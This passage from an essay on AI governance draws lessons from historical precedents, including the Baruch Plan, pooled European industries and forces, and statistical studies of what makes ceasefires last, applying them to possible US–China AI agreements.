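| Who does the dangerous work | An international authority | An international authority | Each government |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At a stage that states would negotiate | After controls are working | Within three months of a ban taking effect |
| What gives a violation away | Any unauthorised mine or plant | Any unauthorised mine or plant | Inspection, which Moscow accepted in principle in November 1946 |
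| What happens to a violator | Other states respond, alone or together | Set punishments, with no veto | National punishment, with the Security Council veto intact |

At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Delegates debated it into 1948, but OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

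### Why the talks failed

Part of the problem was that the plan required Soviet leaders to admit foreign geologists and reveal their uranium while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then abandoned the plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its secrets and received nothing in return. The vote also showed Moscow that it might be outvoted in an authority that decided by majority. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

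Better terms might still have failed, because Stalin wanted a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, a few days before the vote on it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but Holloway thinks this does not show that they wanted an agreement. Offering a reasonable-sounding alternative also helped them deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly.

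American leaders were not ready to give up their lead first either. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without guaranteeing that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army, and its leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it once had in international control.

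These explanations are hard to separate. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American ones. American reluctance to give up the bomb and Soviet determination to build one reinforced each other. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

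Dropping the attack on the veto would probably not have saved the plan, since the Soviet Union's stated reason for abstaining was that the plan did not ban the bomb. Accepting Gromyko's immediate ban would have left the United States with no reliable way to detect the bomb programme that the Soviet Union was secretly running. The episode is evidence of how hard it is to create a joint authority while one rival has a monopoly and the other is rushing to end it. We can learn little from it about whether such an authority could work, because nobody ever set one up.

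### Pooled command of armed forces

The UN's founders also planned a military force. Article 43 of the Charter commits members to make troops available to the Security Council under special agreements. A committee of military chiefs from the five permanent members would have directed these troops. In 1947 the Soviet Union insisted that all five contribute forces of the same size and type, while the others wanted contributions to be comparable overall. The American approach would have made more use of the US Navy and Air Force, which the Soviet Union could not match. The five also disagreed about where to station the troops. No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. Even if the force had existed, any permanent member could have vetoed the use of the force against itself. UN peacekeepers today are national units that governments lend and can withdraw.

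Six European states came closer to a shared army. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm against the Soviet Union. France feared a new German army and proposed a European Defence Community instead. The 1952 treaty would have placed national units of about 13,000 soldiers in mixed corps, with a common budget and a joint administration. NATO's supreme commander, an American, would have led these corps in war. West Germany would have had no army outside the community, while France could have kept separate forces for its colonies.

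In August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop the treaty for a shared army, which France itself had proposed. Some deputies objected to any German soldiers, and others to losing the French army. Britain had refused to join, so France would have faced West Germany without a comparable partner. Stalin's death and the end of the Korean War had also made the Soviet threat seem less urgent. Within a year West Germany joined NATO with a national army. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent. An alliance and some arms limits thus solved much of the problem that had led to the plan for a shared army.

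NATO's Multilateral Force would have pooled nuclear weapons. The United States hoped it would give West Germany a share in nuclear defence and so remove any wish for a German bomb. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from at least three countries on each ship. A trial on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965 showed that a mixed crew could run a warship, but it could not settle who would decide to fire. Washington intended to keep a veto, so the force would not have helped an ally that feared American hesitation.

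Giving every member of the proposed Multilateral Force a veto would have reassured those who feared a rash launch, but it would have weakened deterrence. If each of five governments had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to retaliate after an attack, the chance that all five would agree would be about 33%. France stayed out and built its own force, and Britain offered a different plan. The Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the force in December 1964. In 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear policy but do not command American weapons.

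A simpler form of shared control did enter service in Britain, which hosted 60 American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. A British officer and an American officer had to turn separate keys to launch a missile. This worked between close allies that each wanted only to stop the other from firing alone.

### Pooled industry and materials

European governments had more success when they pooled coal and steel. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed joint control of French and German production, which he said would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. Companies kept ownership of their mines and mills, but the Community's High Authority could tax them, fine those that broke the rules and, with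 the governments' consent, set production quotas in a crisis. During a coal glut in 1959, the High Authority asked for crisis powers and the governments refused.

Since 1949, an international authority had controlled how much of the Ruhr's coal and steel Germany could export, without placing similar limits on France. West Germany accepted the European Coal and Steel Community partly because it ended this arrangement and applied the same rules to both countries. The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union no such benefit, because Moscow was under no restrictions that the plan would have lifted.

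The same six states founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1958. Its treaty makes the community the owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in members' civilian programmes, but gives members and companies that lawfully hold the material an unlimited right to use it. Its ownership rule resembles the plan of 1946, though it exempts material for defence. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 without leaving Euratom. When Britain left in 2020, the community gave up its title to the material in Britain, so joint ownership did not enable the remaining members to withhold any of it.

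| Attempt | What members would pool | Who could command it | Who stayed outside or had a lesser role | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43 forces | Troops on call | The Security Council, with five vetoes | Other states would have had little say | Never formed |
| Coal and Steel Community | Rules for two industries | The High Authority, within limits set by governments | Britain, until 1973 | Until its treaty expired in 2002 |
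| European Defence Community | Most of the members' armies in Europe | NATO's supreme commander in war | Britain | France rejected it in 1954 |
| Euratom | Legal ownership of civilian fissile material | Users, under community safeguards | Military programmes | Still in force |
| Multilateral Force | Ships and nuclear missiles | Members jointly, with an American veto | France | Abandoned in the mid-1960s |

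The two communities that lasted left each government in charge of its own defence. This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only five cases, all among allies or wartime partners. None of them shows that rivals could share an industry that might soon decide the military balance between them.

### Whether coal and steel made war unthinkable

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and have fought none since. Schuman's claim that pooling coal and steel would make war between them materially impossible sounds convincing because both were materials of war and had also been a cause of conflict. In 1923 France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr to take coal that Germany owed them as reparations. The European Coal and Steel Community later gave French steelmakers access to German coal on equal terms, which removed one reason to control German territory. It may also have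 made it easier for France to let the coal-rich Saar join West Germany in 1957.

The timing counts against the stronger claim. Allied troops still occupied West Germany when the community opened, and the country had no army until 1955, so a war with France was already materially impossible. By the time West Germany could have fought, it was in NATO and hosted roughly 250,000 American soldiers. Both countries also feared the Soviet Union far more than each other. In the 1990 article *Back to the Future*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer credited the peace mainly to the division of Europe between two superpowers and to nuclear weapons.

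Democracy probably helped too, but cannot be the whole explanation, because France and Germany were both democracies during the Ruhr occupation. The American guarantee is not enough by itself either, because Greece and Turkey both had it and faced the same Soviet threat, yet came close to war over Cyprus in 1974.

Germany occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Norway never joined the European Coal and Steel Community, but it has been as safe from Germany since then as France has. The peace between France and Germany also outlasted the Soviet Union and the coal and steel treaty, but by then both countries belonged to NATO and the much broader European Union, so this does not point to a single cause. The Allied occupation of Germany and the American guarantee probably prevented war at first, while the community made it easier for France to accept Germany's recovery. For AI, the community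 is a precedent for building trust between states that are already secure from each other, which the United States and China are not.

### What carries over to AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because a difference may explain why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

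The "red light" rule would apply fairly well to AI. If only licensed sites could hold large numbers of AI chips, inspectors who found an unlicensed site would not need to work out what its models did. However, the economic burden would be much greater than in 1946, when uranium and thorium had few commercial uses and states controlled nuclear development. Private companies lead AI development today, so governments would have to buy or restrict part of a major industry.

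Chips are also a weaker point of control than uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, note that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. They also warn that releasing a trained model, which could undermine chip controls, has no direct nuclear parallel.

AI has no good equivalent of denatured nuclear fuel, which contains additives that make it harder to use in weapons. Barnard and colleagues estimated that turning the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons might take two or three years, partly because removing the additives required complex facilities and skilled engineers. Even so, Baruch thought the public overestimated the protection that denaturing gave. The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can easily undo that training. An AI authority would therefore have to keep the weights and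 let outsiders use the model only remotely.

The consultants' case for an authority with its own researchers is at least as strong for AI, because the methods change quickly. A body that only counted chips might miss a new method that needed far fewer of them. Spreading data centres among several countries would follow the 1946 proposal but give much less warning than Baruch's 12 months, because a country that copied the weights could use them at once.

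The order of concessions would cause trouble again. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The United States is months ahead of China in AI and has no monopoly, so it would give up less than Truman would have. But China also has more reason to think it can catch up without a deal, as the Soviet Union did.

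Nuclear rivals eventually reached a point where more weapons added little to their security. Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other states. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being strategically valuable. If no such point exists, the leading state will always have something to gain by keeping its best models out of a shared project.

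## What makes a truce last: evidence from many ceasefires

Rival great powers have seldom limited or shared their weapons, so it is hard to tell which of several plausible explanations accounts for each failure. Ceasefires are much more common and last anywhere from weeks to generations, so political scientists can compare them to find out whether the terms of an agreement affect how long it lasts.

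### What Fortna measured

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997. She followed each one until the same two states went to war again or her data ran out. By the usual definition, a war involves at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a truce can count as intact in her data despite raids and shelling.

She recorded which measures each agreement contained, such as troop withdrawals, demilitarised zones, limits on arms, peacekeepers, outside guarantees, and joint commissions for settling disputes. She tested these measures separately and combined them into a score for the agreement's overall strength. She expected them to work in three ways. A demilitarised zone reduces the incentive to attack by making surprise harder. Monitors reduce each side's uncertainty about what the other intends. A joint commission can stop an accident,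 such as a patrol straying across the line, from growing into a war.

Fortna compared the ceasefires by their **hazard rate**, the chance that a surviving truce will fail in the next period. If 20 of 100 ceasefires collapse in their first year, the hazard rate for that year is 20%. If 8 of the remaining 80 collapse in the second year, the rate falls to 10%. The second-year rate is based on 80 truces because the 20 that already failed can't fail again.

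Her statistical model, called a Weibull model, has the form

h(t) = λ p tᵖ⁻¹

where *t* is the time since the ceasefire, *λ* depends on the war and the agreement, and *p* determines whether the danger grows or fades. If *p* is 0.5, the hazard after four years is half what it was after one year, and after sixteen years it is a quarter. If *p* is 1, the hazard never changes. The data determine *p*, so the researcher does not have to assume that old truces are safer than new ones.

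The model can also use truces that have not failed. The Korean armistice had lasted 44 years by 1997, and nobody could know when or whether it would end, so the model counts it as a peace of at least 44 years. Leaving it out would have removed one of the most successful cases, and treating 1997 as its end would have made it look like a failure.

The effect of a lower yearly risk of collapse adds up over time. A truce with a steady 10% risk of collapse each year has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If a demilitarised zone cut the yearly risk to 5%, that chance would be 60%.

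Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer, even after she allowed for how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how powerful each state was. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeeping and joint commissions all affected how long peace lasted. But it is hard to separate their effects with only 48 cases, especially because agreements tend to combine several measures. A truce with a wide demilitarised zone, for example, usually has monitors too. We can therefore be more confident that strong agreements help than about which measures make the difference.

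### Werner and Yuen's objection

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring and penalties help former enemies cooperate, but think this approach neglects the more basic question of whether each side still prefers the terms it accepted to what it could get by fighting again. Both sides learn from fighting what more fighting would bring. If one army keeps winning, both sides will probably agree about who would win the next battle and can write terms to match. If the advantage has shifted back and forth, or outsiders have stopped the war early, each side may believe it gave up too much.

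Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires produced by outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail, even after accounting for the strength of the agreement. Truces lasted longer after wars in which the battles had pointed consistently towards one result. They also found some evidence that later changes in relative power endangered peace. They concluded that strong terms were relevant but might not be the most important influence.

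The Arab–Israeli war of 1948 shows why it is hard to choose between these explanations. Fortna asks why one ceasefire in that war failed within three months while the next lasted for years. The UN Security Council ordered the first in July, when both sides still hoped to gain by fighting, and in October Israel attacked Egyptian forces in the Negev desert. By the time Egypt signed an armistice in February 1949, Israel had clearly won. Werner and Yuen would expect an armistice signed after a clear victory to last, but this one also set up a demilitarised zone and a joint commission with a UN chairman, as Fortna would recommend.

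The two accounts can also both be right. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 100 units, and a war for all of it would cost each of them 20. A state with a 75% chance of winning would expect 75 − 20 = 55 units from war, more than the 50 it already holds, so it would attack. If a demilitarised zone and monitors removed the advantage of surprise and raised the cost to 30, war would be worth only 45 and the truce would hold. If the state's chance of winning then rose to 90%, war would be worth 60 and the truce would fail. The agreement raises the chance of winning at which war becomes attractive from 70% to 80%, so the truce can survive a moderate change in power but not a large one.

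### What later tests found

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, extended Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 but found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace did last longer after wars in which the victor replaced the loser's government, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan after 1945. This benefit faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it imposed a democracy.

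The longer period may explain part of the disagreement. UN peacekeeping began only in 1948, so the earlier wars provide little evidence of its effects. The two world wars also ended in crushing defeats, after which peace probably depended little on the text of the armistice. Fortna's result may therefore describe the more limited wars since 1945 fairly well without applying to all modern wars, but it would be unwise to treat it as settled.

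Nobody could use regime change to stabilise relations between the United States and China, because it would first require defeating a nuclear power. The finding about regime change is still a useful warning about the statistics, because some of the longest periods of peace followed the complete defeat of one side. A rival that expects the same treatment has a strong reason to fight.

In 2003, Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush similarly found that peace after militarised disputes, most of which stopped short of war, lasted longer when one side had imposed a settlement than when the two sides had negotiated one. This is consistent with Werner and Yuen's findings, because the fragile truces they identified were those that outsiders had pressed on both sides.

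Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, examined outside pressure on ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with truces that broke down, while military pressure was associated with longer peace. Economic pressure made no difference in the long run. Outsiders may choose to intervene in unusual wars, so she also compared pairs of ceasefires that were as similar as possible except that only one had come under pressure, and the results held.

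Werner and Yuen's finding on outside pressure has therefore held up for diplomacy but not for military pressure. A likely reason is that a diplomat who persuades two armies to stop fighting changes little about what they would gain by resuming, while an outside power willing to use force may change that a great deal. But these studies cover many of the same wars, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

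### Korea

The Korean War began in June 1950. The armies advanced and retreated along the peninsula for a year, but the front barely moved after talks began in July 1951. Two more years of heavy casualties convinced both sides that neither could win without unacceptable losses, and on 27 July 1953 the commanders of the UN, North Korean and Chinese forces signed an armistice. South Korea refused to sign, and no peace treaty has followed.

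Under the Korean armistice, each army moved two kilometres back from the front, leaving a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide across the peninsula. A commission of ten officers, five from each side, was to handle violations. Inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to check at ports that neither side brought in additional weapons. In October 1953 the United States signed a treaty promising to help defend South Korea, where it has kept troops ever since.

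Some of these measures soon collapsed. The UN Command stopped the port inspections in the South in 1956, accusing the North of obstructing them. The following year it announced it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into the South. North Korea later built its own. The truce passed one test of a durable settlement by preventing another war for decades, but it clearly failed another because it did not restrain arms.

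The joint commission proved useful in August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the pruning of a tree inside the truce area. The United States sent bombers and an aircraft carrier towards Korea. Kim Il Sung, the North's leader, sent a message of regret through the commission, and the two sides then agreed to keep their guards apart. But the commission could act only with both sides' consent. North Korea stopped attending its full meetings in 1991, after the UN Command chose a South Korean general to lead its delegation.

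Violence also moved to the sea off Korea's west coast, where the armistice had set no boundary, but none of the incidents there became a war. The two navies fought in 1999 and 2002. In 2010 a South Korean warship sank, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo. The North shelled a nearby island later that year.

American protection and the prospect of enormous casualties probably explain much of the peace in Korea, since it survived the loss of the inspectors and the decline of the commission. The demilitarised zone still helps, because it keeps ordinary soldiers apart and makes any large crossing unmistakable. The armistice also ended the last open war between the United States and China, though they agreed to it when neither could reach the other's cities with nuclear missiles.

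### Egypt and Israel

Egypt and Israel fought major wars in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. After 1956, UN troops patrolled the Egyptian side of the border, but only with Egypt's consent. President Gamal Abdel Nasser ordered them out in May 1967, and war began less than three weeks later.

The fighting between Israel and Egypt in October 1973 ended under heavy American and Soviet pressure. The first ceasefire failed within hours, and Israeli forces then surrounded an Egyptian army. The two sides later made much more careful agreements. In January 1974 they agreed to separate their forces, with UN troops in a buffer zone between them and limits on the soldiers and weapons nearby. In September 1975 Israel agreed to withdraw beyond two mountain passes in the Sinai desert that an invading army would have to use.

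Israel would not give up its view of the passes without a substitute. Each country therefore kept an electronic surveillance station there, American civilians ran three smaller ones, and both governments received pictures from American reconnaissance flights. Because both sides could see the same roads, neither had to believe the other's promises. The arrangement gave away few secrets because it covered nearly empty desert instead of barracks or factories.

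Egypt and Israel agreed on the outline of a permanent peace at Camp David in September 1978. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, half of the accords became the 1979 peace treaty and the other half, on the Palestinians, came to nothing. Israel returned all of Sinai by April 1982. Egypt accepted limits on its forces in Sinai that became stricter towards the border, with up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks near the Suez Canal and only civilian police in the easternmost strip. Israel accepted a much narrower tank-free zone on its side of the border.

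Reflecting a lesson from 1967, the treaty also barred either country from sending the monitors away by itself. When it became clear that the Soviet Union would veto a UN force, the United States helped set up an independent one, which took over in 1982.

Peace between Egypt and Israel survived the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981, Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 and the Egyptian revolution of 2011. As armed groups spread through Sinai, Israel repeatedly let Egypt bring in more troops than the treaty permitted. Because there was a procedure for changing the limits by consent, the two sides could adapt the settlement without breaking it.

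Separating the forces was only one reason the peace between Egypt and Israel lasted. Egypt had recovered the land it had fought for, so it had far less to gain from another war. The United States gave both countries billions of dollars in aid. Israel's other neighbours were also much less likely to attack once Egypt had made peace. The monitors mattered most in the 1970s, when they made it safe for Israel to give up territory in stages.

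### How selection can mislead

Strong and weak agreements are hard to compare because governments don't assign them at random, but negotiate them with the danger of another war in mind. Strong agreements may last because they come from easy cases. Two exhausted enemies may readily accept inspectors because neither plans to attack. If so, it would be a mistake to credit the inspectors for a peace that would have lasted without them.

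*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes a version of this argument about treaties in general. States usually comply with their treaties despite weak enforcement, but those treaties often ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence for the conclusion other scholars had drawn from it, that enforcement matters little. Drivers would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour without any police, but that would not show whether they would obey a limit of 50. The paper defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty needs stronger enforcement because states have more to gain by cheating.

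The opposite bias is also possible. Governments may insist on strong terms because they expect trouble, much as hospitals give the most treatment to their sickest patients. Suppose there are 100 hard cases and 100 easy ones. In hard cases, 60% of truces fail with weak terms and 40% with strong ones. In easy cases, 20% fail with weak terms and 10% with strong ones. Half of all the truces have strong terms, which always help, but their apparent effect depends entirely on who gets them:

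| Truces with strong terms | Failure rate with strong terms | Failure rate with weak terms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hard cases and 20 easy ones | 34% | 28% |
| 50 hard cases and 50 easy ones | 25% | 40% |
| 20 hard cases and 80 easy ones | 16% | 52% |

Strong terms look harmful if most of the strong agreements are in hard cases, and more than twice as effective as they are if most are in easy cases.

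In her 2004 book, *Peace Time*, Fortna found that the states in her ceasefires usually put more effort into building peace where it is hardest to keep. If so, her results are more likely to understate the value of strong terms than to exaggerate it, and the objection of Downs and colleagues is less damaging to her work than to studies of routine compliance. But she could judge difficulty only by signs that researchers can observe, such as past wars between the same states. She could not detect a leader who had privately decided never to fight again and signed a strong agreement for that reason. Statistical studies of alliances have the same weakness.

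### How far the evidence reaches

All these studies concern states that had already fought each other, had learned from the war what their armies could do, and feared another. The United States and China have no such evidence of how AI would affect a war between them, so Werner and Yuen's reasoning suggests that they may disagree more about how a war would go than most states that sign a ceasefire. A sudden advance in AI could also make an agreement's terms outdated much sooner than the slow changes in power that followed most of these wars.

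Demilitarised zones work because armies take time to move and are easy to see. An Egyptian armoured column at 20 kilometres an hour would need about ten hours to cross the 200 kilometres of Sinai, with monitors watching for most of the way. AI competition has no front line to pull back from. A copy of a large model's weights could cross a fast network connection in a quarter of an hour, so a promise to withdraw them would mean little. A government's withdrawal of chips would be easier to see, but their owners could still use them remotely.

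Joint commissions depend less on geography. American and Chinese officials could examine a break-in by an AI agent much as officers in Korea examined a shooting, and the incident channel that the two governments have agreed to set up could become a place to do this. But officials might not know who controlled the agent, while the officers in Korea knew which army the soldiers belonged to.
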